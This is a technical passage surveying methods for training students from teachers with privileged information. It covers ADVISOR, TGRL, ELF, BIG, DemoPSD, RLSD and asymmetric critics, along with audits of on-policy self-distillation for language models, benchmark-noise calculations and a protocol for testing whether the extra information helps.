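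If the teacher always picks a single action, w is the auxiliary actor's probability for that action, raised to the power α. With α = 4, w is 0.5⁴, or 6%, in the middle of the corridor, where the auxiliary actor gives each direction a probability of 50%. The student therefore learns almost entirely from reward there. When an end comes into view, w rises to 100%. For the three doors without a code in Poisoned Doors, w is about 1%.

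Weihs and colleagues compared families of methods on Poisoned Doors and on Lava Crossing, a grid task in which the agent must avoid lava and the maximum reward is 1. In one version of Lava Crossing, the teacher gave random advice near the goal.

| | Poisoned Doors | Lava Crossing | Lava Crossing, corrupted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
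| Imitation and reinforcement learning | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Methods using recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

ADVISOR works even with the corrupted teacher because its auxiliary actor can't predict random advice any better than advice based on hidden information, so the weight on imitation falls in both cases.

They also tested agents that had to reach given coordinates or find a given type of object in simulated homes. The table shows success rates after 10% of training and at the end of training.

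| | Coordinates, 10% | Coordinates, end | Object, 10% | Object, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

In the object task, ADVISOR was far ahead early on, but reinforcement learning alone finished slightly higher. The teacher's main benefit there was speed.

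The weight can mislead the student. Suppose the teacher brakes for a hidden pedestrian in 10% of situations that look alike to the student, and drives on in the rest. With α = 4, the weight is 66% when the teacher drives on but only 0.01% when it brakes. The imitation loss then trains the student almost exclusively to drive on, so the student must learn any caution from the reward. Weihs and colleagues also consider distances that take into account all the states that look the same to the student, which would remove this imbalance.

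The weight also doesn't depend on where an action leads. In Frozen Lake, if the expert always starts with the same step onto the ice, the auxiliary actor can predict that step perfectly. ADVISOR then trains the student to copy it, even though the student can't see the weak patch.

### Comparing with a student that ignores the teacher

*TGRL* (teacher-guided reinforcement learning; Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the teacher's influence according to its effect on reward. It trains one student on reward and imitation together and a second on reward alone. It then increases the teacher's influence when the first student earns more reward than the second and reduces it when the first earns less.

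The method comes from a constrained problem, which is to maximize reward and agreement with the teacher, provided that the student earns at least as much as it would without a teacher. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 gives the objective

reward − (c / (1 + μ)) × imitation loss

where c is the initial weight of the imitation loss. The multiplier μ rises while the taught student is behind and falls while it is ahead.

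This could correct the mistake in Frozen Lake, since a student that follows the expert onto the ice soon earns less reward than one that learned to walk around. But TGRL has to train two policies, and it uses one coefficient for the whole task, so unlike ADVISOR, it can't follow the teacher fully in one part of the corridor and ignore it in another.

### Rewarding the student for finding out

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, by Walsman and colleagues (2023), concerns teachers whose results no student could match without the same information. The paper gives conditions under which a student can still learn the best policy available to it from such a teacher's advice alone. For other cases, it proposes ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), which also uses reward.

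ELF trains a follower that imitates the teacher and an explorer that learns from reward. The explorer gets a bonus for reaching situations in which the follower would do well. If V(x) is the reward that the follower can expect from x onward, the explorer's reward for moving from x to x′ is

r + V(x′) − V(x)

The tiger problem, a standard example, shows why this helps. One door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The student can listen for the tiger, with a penalty of 1. In the simplest version, listening always reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows, so it never listens. A follower that hasn't listened opens a door at random and earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. If it has practised in situations the explorer reaches, it opens the right door after listening and earns 10. The explorer therefore gets an immediate reward of −1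 + 10 − (−45) = 54 for listening.

The bonuses don't change which policy is best. They add up to the same total over a whole game, whatever the explorer does, because the value added when it enters a situation is subtracted when it leaves.

### Learning without a reward

Sometimes there are demonstrations but no reward signal. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, address this case with a method called BIG, which also requires a simulator. It works in three stages:

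1. Infer from the demonstrations what the teacher was trying to achieve, allowing for the hidden information it acted on.
2. Ask the engineer where it is safe to explore and how much exploring costs there.
3. Train a student to earn as much as possible under these estimated rewards, given what it can observe.

The inference has to account for the hidden information because the teacher's choices can otherwise be misleading about its goals. In one of the experiments, the teacher preferred a route with no penalty but had to take one with a penalty whenever the first was unavailable. The hidden condition had two possible values, one of which had a 90% probability. A method that ignored the condition learned misleading rewards and produced a worse student.

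The engineer has to specify the penalty for exploring because it can't be learned from the demonstrations. A teacher that knows where the tiger is would never listen, whether the penalty for listening was 1 or 1,000. BIG expresses the reward for exploring as a fraction k of the highest possible reward. In the tiger problem, the true penalty of 1 corresponds to k = −0.1.

If k is too low, the student hardly explores and may open a door at random. As k approaches 1, the student listens more, and at k = 1 it never opens a door. In a larger grid version with image inputs, a range of intermediate values of k worked about as well as a hand-designed reward.

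Vuorio and colleagues assumed that the safe places to explore were known, and they used the correct formula for inferring the hidden information instead of learning one. The experiments therefore show that the approach can work when the engineer supplies good assumptions, but not how to obtain those assumptions for a real robot.

### Discounting advice one token at a time

For language models, *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the teacher's influence wherever teacher and student disagree. The method's target for each token k is

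tₖ ∝ pₖ^(1−α) qₖ^α

where p is the informed teacher's distribution and q the student's. With α = 0 the student follows the teacher completely, and with α = 1 it keeps its own prediction. Here α grows with the Jensen-Shannon divergence d, a symmetric measure of disagreement, up to a limit of 0.15:

α = 0.15 × (2σ(βd) − 1)

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 toward 1 as d grows, and β controls how quickly it rises.

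The target and the loss are both built from KL divergences, with no reward term. The method uses correctness only to select the teacher's extra information, which is one of the student's successful attempts, so it skips questions on which every attempt failed.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in four sciences. Their baselines included SDPO, the version of on-policy self-distillation that uses feedback or a correct attempt.

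| | GRPO | SDPO | DemoPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60.5% | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| At least one of 16 attempts correct | 75.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| Average accuracy on GPQA, a harder test of unfamiliar questions | not reported | 46.5% | 54.4% |

On GPQA chemistry, SDPO's accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training, while DemoPSD's accuracy held up. This is the strongest result, since protecting performance on unfamiliar questions is the reason for limiting the teacher. But there is no GPQA score for GRPO, so we can't tell whether reward alone would have done as well.

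The gains on the training subjects are less certain. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each subject, and the accuracies they report match those of the best settings in their sensitivity test. In biology, β = 70 gave 39.3%, but β = 100 gave 36.9%, the same as SDPO.

The limit on α also prevents the method from removing much of a strong teacher's influence. Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to a token that reveals the answer and the student assigns it 0.1%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the target still assigns that token 70% when α is at its limit.

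A student may disagree strongly with the teacher because it lacks the information it needs to follow, or because it hasn't learned the step yet. ADVISOR tries to separate the two cases by training an auxiliary actor to imitate the teacher as well as it can. DemoPSD instead compares the teacher with the student's current predictions, so it may discount a useful correction along with a leaked answer.

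### Letting only the critic see more

Extra information can also help judge the student's actions without suggesting any. Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the total future reward. Training makes an action more likely if its reward plus the critic's prediction for the new situation exceeds the critic's prediction for the old one.

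Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use privileged information, an arrangement called an asymmetric actor-critic. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2018) gave the actor camera images and the critic the simulator's full state. The critic could then learn to evaluate the robot's movements without having to interpret images.

The actor isn't trained to copy an informed teacher, so it doesn't learn the average of that teacher's actions. It can learn to hire the marquee because doing so earns a good reward. However, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a critic's estimates can be biased if it receives the hidden state but not the student's history.

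In the fair example, waiting and buying the forecast cost 0.5 each, and the organiser's booking on Thursday is worth 9.5 with the forecast and 8 without it. Suppose the student buys the forecast in half the weeks it waits.

The critic sees what Thursday's forecast is but not whether the organiser has bought it. Its prediction for Thursday is therefore the average of 9.5 and 8, which is 8.75. Subtracting the costs gives these values for Monday's choices:

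| Monday's choice | Critic sees only the hidden state | Critic also sees the history |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the marquee | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wait | 8.25 | 7.5 |
| Wait and buy the forecast | 7.75 | 8.5 |

The state-only critic reverses the order, always rating buying 0.5 below waiting, however often the student buys. Its estimates include the price of the forecast but can't be higher when the student has read it. With such a critic, the student won't learn to buy the forecast.

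In general, write h for the student's history and s for the hidden state. A critic that sees both satisfies

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h]

so its predictions average to the correct value for a student that knows only h. The average of V(s) given h can be different, because V(s) mixes students that know different things. Baisero and Amato found that a critic with both inputs reached better policies, or reached them faster, than critics with only one of the two.

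The bias comes from using the critic's prediction in place of later rewards. If training uses the rewards the student received and only subtracts the critic's prediction for the current state, even a state-only critic introduces no bias. The subtracted amount is the same whichever action the student takes, so it changes only the noise.

### Reward for the direction, the teacher for the size

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage A, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. Yang and colleagues use an informed teacher to distribute this credit unevenly. Their method, RLSD (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and self-distillation), works as follows for each token the student wrote:

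1. Compute how much the extra information changes the token's log-probability: Δ = log p − log q.
2. Turn this into a weight, w = exp(sign(A) Δ). In a successful attempt, tokens that the teacher favours get more credit. In a failed one, tokens that it disfavours get more blame.
3. Limit w to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 and blend it with GRPO's uniform credit:

Â = A × [(1 − λ) + λ clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)]

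The multiplier is always positive, so only the reward determines whether training reinforces or discourages a token. Suppose a failed attempt contains the correct step "14", which has a probability of 80% under the student and 99% under the teacher. With A = −1 and λ = 0.5, the token's advantage is −0.90, so training still discourages it, but slightly less than GRPO would. A wrong "16", with a probability of 10% under the student and 1% under the teacher, has an advantage of −1.10, so training discourages it slightly more than GRPO would.

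*EviSD* (2026) applies the same principle to models that search for information, and adjusts credit only for the words in their search queries and answers.

RLSD averaged 56.2% on Yang and colleagues' five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO. It also did better after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400. The teacher's only privileged information was the final answer.

This gain is surprisingly large for such a small intervention. In the experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero by step 50. By the formula above, the teacher can therefore change a token's credit by at most 10%, and for the last 150 steps RLSD is the same as GRPO. The results have no error margins. (The paper also prints a version of the objective that omits λ and doesn't always limit w, which would give the teacher more influence.)

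A retest by Heakl and colleagues gave mixed results. In their geometry experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% with RLSD and 41.2% with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 58.4% before training, averaged 58.5% with RLSD and 57.4% with GRPO.

Heakl and colleagues argue that RLSD's signal is too vague because it can give a filler word the same weight as a decisive step. Their method, CEPO, compares the teacher with a second copy of the model that has read a wrong answer. A token gets extra credit if the right answer makes it more likely than the wrong one does. CEPO had the best average score on both models, 43.4% and 60.6%, but it used five times the learning rate of the other methods, so the contrast between answers may not explain the whole difference.

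### Does the teacher's approval measure progress?

RLSD and CEPO assume that a token matters more if extra information makes it more likely. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) instead defines the ideal as favouring a token exactly when writing it raises the model's chance of eventually getting the answer right. If a student phrases a correct step in a way the teacher wouldn't, the teacher can give that step a low probability even though it leads to the answer.

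*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the two agree. For each attempt at a mathematics problem, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but incorrect one. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the incorrect one.

They averaged the scores over each attempt and checked whether correct attempts scored higher. On AIME 2025, with the open model gpt-oss-20b, a correct attempt outscored an incorrect one in 50.5% of comparisons, which is about chance. Explanations written for a different attempt at the same problem didn't reliably help. The explanations contained useful information that the token probabilities didn't reflect, since a separate judge given the same inputs could pick the better attempt about 94% of the time.

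GRPO alone reached 64.2%, but adding these scores to its advantages, in five different ways, lowered the result to between 24.2% and 33.9%.

Biology questions gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B learned with SDPO from a teacher that had read the correct answer. Correct attempts outscored incorrect ones in 92% of comparisons with thinking mode off and 81% with it on, and accuracy rose by 27 points with it off and 28 with it on. The two experiments differ in model, subject, extra information and training method, so they don't prove that a better score caused the better training. But checking how often correct attempts outscore incorrect ones takes little enough compute to do before training.

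Scores that fail this check can still be right for individual tokens, although Nguyen and colleagues say they cannot. A score could rank the possible next tokens correctly at every position but have a much larger scale at some positions than at others. A few positions would then dominate the average for the attempt. In a separate analysis of one of their methods, the 10% of positions where the model was least certain accounted for 57% to 71% of the total size of the token advantages.

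The training results don't directly refute RLSD either. The additive methods could change a token's advantage by up to 0.5, enough to flip the sign of a small advantage, whereas RLSD can't change the sign because it only multiplies the advantage by a positive number.

However, keeping every sign the same doesn't fully preserve the update's direction. Suppose two tokens affect separate parameters, and each would move its parameter by 1. If their weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.1, the signs and the total stay the same, but almost all of the update now goes to one parameter. RLSD's narrow limits prevent such a large shift, but they also restrict how much the teacher can help.

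### When to imitate and when to learn from reward

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating an informed expert with reinforcement learning that uses no privileged information. It uses a simple theoretical model, in which observations usually reveal the hidden state, and experiments on simulated walking robots.

Imitation takes less computation than reinforcement learning because it separates learning to act from learning to recognize the state, as in *Learning by Cheating*. The choice between them depended mainly on how randomly the hidden state changed. Imitation worked well when the changes were predictable, and reinforcement learning gained the advantage as they became more random.

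Suppose, for example, that a noisy sensor reads a hidden state that is either A or B, and each reading is wrong 20% of the time. If the state stays the same, a majority vote over nine readings is wrong only 2% of the time, so the student can soon identify the state almost as reliably as the expert. If the state changes at random before every reading, earlier readings don't help and the student is still wrong 20% of the time. An expert that sees the state never needs to allow for such errors, but a student trained on its own reward can learn that a more cautious action gets more reward.

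Song and colleagues also found that, as in the Amazon experiment, the best expert isn't always the best one to imitate.

Whether to use the teacher also depends on the training budget. In ADVISOR's object search, the teacher was well worth using if training had to be short, but with the full budget, leaving it out would not have hurt the success rate.

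## Testing whether the extra information made the difference

A student can score higher after learning from an informed teacher even if the teacher's extra information contributed nothing. To measure its contribution, engineers have to train a second student the same way from a teacher that lacks the information.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) compares OPSD with and without solutions in the teacher's input. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 25.3% on four mathematics tests before training. It reached 36.1% after learning from a teacher given the solutions, and 32.0% after learning from a teacher given only the problems. The solutions therefore account for about 4 of the 11 points gained.

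### Doubts about Vapnik's framework

SVM+ also differs from an ordinary SVM in its correcting function and extra settings, so it could do better even if x\* contained only random numbers. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) raise this doubt in the subtitle of *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, "Is really privileged information that helps?" One way to test this is to run SVM+ twice with the same tuning, once with the real x\* and once with random features. Only the difference between those two runs measures what x\* contributed.

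*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* raises the same doubt about newer methods. It tests leading methods in a wide variety of application domains and concludes that they fail to transfer knowledge from x\* effectively. When x\* was replaced with zeros in TRAM, TRAM still had an early lead over the ordinary network, which later caught up. That lead came from the architecture, but a comparison that stopped too early would have attributed it to x\*.

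Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, used attributes, bounding boxes and tags as extra information about training images, and found that they can improve classification. *Robust learning with imperfect privileged information* modifies SVM+ to cope with noisy or missing privileged features, and reports good results on real datasets. But under either explanation, a student with a teacher could outperform one without.

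Yang and colleagues' search-ranking tests are better evidence for the framework, because a teacher given only x barely helped in them. In the synthetic experiment with clean labels, the student trained only on the teacher's answers, so a teacher given random numbers could not have taught it anything. The criticism therefore applies to particular methods and datasets, not to every use of privileged information.

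### How much a 30-question test can show

Most of the evidence on OPSD comes from competitions with 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the questions, never solves another 10, and solves the rest half the time. Its expected score is 50%. With one attempt per question, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(10 × ½ × ½) = 1.6, or 5.3 percentage points.

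| Attempts per question | Standard deviation of one model's score | Standard deviation of the difference between two such models | Difference that would be hard to explain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column is twice the one before it. The 15 points in the first row match the largest spread between random seeds that Robert and Qader report.

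Giving the model more attempts at each question reduces only the noise from sampling answers. The result still depends on the training seed, and a student can still happen to improve more on these 30 questions than it would on others.

Choosing when to stop training can also create a false gain. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tried two ways of applying the loss to more of a long answer. Both seemed to add about four points, but the best checkpoint was at step 25 for the new versions and step 50 for the original. At step 25, the new versions led the original by less than one point.

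### Four audits of self-distillation

Shrestha and Tessier's study is one of four from 2026 that separate the effect of the solution from that of the rest of OPSD. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 10,000 science problems. Thinking mode was always off for the students and either on or off for the teacher. They did one training run per condition.

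*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* introduces OP²SD, in which the teacher's prompt includes a different problem and its solution, with a note that this material is not a hint for the current problem. The students were again Qwen3 models, with one training run per condition and 48 attempts per test question.

Zhang and colleagues wrote or selected six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. All six end with the same answer. The researchers trained two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B, and tested them on 384 problems. Most of the main comparisons used several training seeds.

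*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* compares teachers with and without the solution across three sizes of Qwen3, five competitions and three training seeds. It also traces the solution's effect from the teacher's answers to the student's.

The table shows how many points the correct solution added, compared with no solution or a solution to another problem. The averages cover different tests.

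| | Model | Teacher's thinking mode | Student's thinking mode in the test | Compared with no solution | Compared with another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier, mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 / 4 / 8 billion | on | off | +4.1 / +9.0 / −0.9 | |
| Shrestha and Tessier, mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 / 4 / 8 billion | off | off | | −9.9 / −7.2 / −8.1 |
| *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* | Qwen3, 1.7 / 4 / 8 billion | on | off | −1.4 / −15.2 / −8.6 | |
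| *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | on | on | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* | Qwen3, 4 / 8 billion | off | off | | −3.0 / −10.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, polished solution | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | on | on | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full trace at step 50 | SmolLM3, 3 billion | on | on | +2.0 | |

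### What students learn from a thinking teacher

All four audits found that a teacher in thinking mode can improve a student that trains with thinking off, even if the teacher hasn't read the solution.

In Shrestha and Tessier's results, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on three competitions from 19% to 50% with thinking off. But the untrained model already scored 62.5% with thinking on, and training raised that only to about 64.4%, with or without the solutions. Most of the improvement therefore brought the student closer to what the model could already do with thinking on. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* calls this "reasoning arbitrage".

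The gains also came mainly on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. In the OP²SD study, the 1.7-billion-parameter model attempted each of the 90 test problems 48 times and never solved 22 of them. After OPSD, it averaged 0.14 correct answers per 48 attempts on those 22 problems, and OP²SD did no better. On problems it had solved 25 to 36 times before training, it gave 4.5 more correct answers after OPSD and 7.1 more after OP²SD.

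The audits disagree about what the solution adds to a thinking teacher. For the 4-billion-parameter model tested with thinking off, it added nine points in one study and cost 15 in another. Several differences could contribute:

- The training problems came from different collections.
- Shrestha and Tessier chose the best checkpoint for each student, using two of the four tests in the average. The other study compared all students at step 100. At step 20, its students had scored one to two points higher with the solution than without it.
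- Shrestha and Tessier's informed teacher also read an instruction to explore different approaches and not be afraid to "backtrack or reconsider". The teacher without a solution got no such instruction, so part of the nine points may come from the wording.

The 15-point loss is an average over three training runs, so it is less likely to be an accident of one run. But neither result justifies a general rule about models of this size.

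Zhang and colleagues found small benefits. The polished solution added 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but the effect is not significant after correcting for the six versions they tested. In SmolLM3, the full trace added 2.0 points when the student could think and subtracted 10.6 when it couldn't, so a study that tested only one mode would have missed one of these effects.

### When another problem's solution works better

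Removing the solution shortens the teacher's prompt and can change its instructions. Replacing it with another problem's solution keeps the prompt similar, so this control isolates the value of having the solution to the given problem.

In the OP²SD study, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 20.4% before training, 31.1% after learning from a teacher with the right solution, and 41.4% after learning from a teacher with the wrong one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a single algebra example used throughout training also worked, and it worked about as well with an error in it. But not every text helped:

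| What the 4-billion-parameter teacher read | Student's average |
|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 18.7% |
| Right solution | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1% |
| One algebra example | 28.5% |
| The same example with an error | 29.6% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. When they gave the teacher a solution of the same length from another problem instead of the right one, the student scored about two points lower, close to the score of a student whose teacher had no solution.

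The cap on the loss may explain the conflict. In every comparison where the wrong solution clearly did better, the teacher had thinking mode off and the loss capped each vocabulary entry's contribution at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues used a cap of 0.05, as in the original OPSD. Hossain and colleagues proved that the cap reverses the gradient on the entries it affects. A tiny cap affects almost every entry that has a higher probability under the teacher than under the student.

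Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 61% and 39%. Their contributions to the forward KL are about 0.010 and −0.010. Capping each contribution at 0.05 changes neither, so training moves the student toward the teacher. Capping each at 10⁻⁶ removes the first token's gradient and leaves only the second's, so training raises the second token's probability and moves the student away from the teacher.

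If this happened in the experiments, the wrong solution's advantage doesn't show that it made a better teacher. One control run in the OP²SD study supports this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter teacher read only the problem and both models had thinking off, so the teacher and student started out identical and training should have changed nothing. Instead, the student's average fell from 18.7% to 0.8%. A tiny cap could have caused this by amplifying rounding differences between the two copies. Other evidence is mixed. In Shrestha and Tessier's mathematics experiments with a non-thinking teacher, the solution changed the teacher's predictions. The 8-billion-parameter student's predictions shifted slightly in the opposite direction, but the 4-billion-parameter student's shifted in the same direction.

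Smaller implementation details also affected the results, including the position of the filler tokens that make the prompts in a batch equally long. When the OP²SD researchers moved this filler from the end of the prompt to the beginning, the 4-billion-parameter student's average rose from 26.1% to 30.8% with other problems' solutions and fell from 23.1% to 20.0% with the right ones.

### A teacher can use a solution without teaching it

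*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* examines where the benefit of having the solution is lost. The researchers selected problems that the model had failed to solve in 12 attempts. In new attempts, the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 1% of them unaided, 2% with another problem's solution and 64% with the right one. The solution also helped it recover from a student's mistake, raising its success rate from 66% to 88.5%.

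But the same teacher was poor at recognizing mistakes. When researchers asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, teachers given the solution detected only 13% to 25.5% of the errors, depending on model size. In most settings, the KL divergence between teacher and student was also about as large on correct answers as on wrong ones. A teacher can finish an answer correctly by following the solution, without identifying what the student did wrong.

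Students can also learn to predict corrections without using them. In a small pilot, students trained on verified corrections of their errors became better at predicting corrections on new problems, but they didn't recover from errors more reliably when they wrote the answers themselves. The untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of the test questions, so there was little room to improve.

An engineer therefore can't replace the training comparison with a test of the teacher. Shrestha and Tessier found that measuring how closely the student's predictions follow the solution's influence can't replace it either. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on science problems scored highest on this measure, yet it did better on all three science tests when its teacher had no solution.

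### A test protocol

1. **Train matched students.** Give one teacher the real x\*, one nothing, and one the x\* of another case. Keep the instructions, thinking modes, training cases and loss the same. If teacher and student would be identical without x\*, the untrained model can stand in for the student with an uninformed teacher. Training that pair anyway is a useful check of the software, because the student shouldn't change.

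2. **Match the computing time.** The controls above cost almost the same as the main run, but reinforcement learning doesn't. At the step times that Robert and Qader cite, 100 steps of OPSD take as long as 184 steps of GRPO. Choose the stopping point on separate problems, and report the scores at several common steps as well.

3. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** Three runs per condition are a reasonable minimum, and a few hundred test questions are much better than 30. Compare the students question by question, since this removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

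4. **Test every mode the model offers.** Include the untrained model in each mode, with the full token budget. Otherwise, a student that has learned to imitate its own thinking mode can look as if it has learned something new.

5. **Measure success over many tries.** On AIME 2025, OPSD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score from 37.4% to 40.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts fell from 70% to 65%. With other problems' solutions it fell to 63.3%, so knowing the right answer is not the only possible cause of lost diversity.

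6. **Check calibration where the student can't know the answer.** For a forecaster, collect cases that looked alike at the time and ended differently, such as the 100 Mondays. The forecasts should be close to 59%, and each one should be reasonable by itself as well as on average. For mathematics, delete a number that the problem needs and count how often the student invents one. Run the same test on the control students, because language models also invent facts for reasons unrelated to privileged information.

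7. **Use a second model family and recent tests.** Robert and Qader note that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo. They also report that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A gain that appears only in Qwen, or only on old competitions, may reflect what the model saw before this training began.
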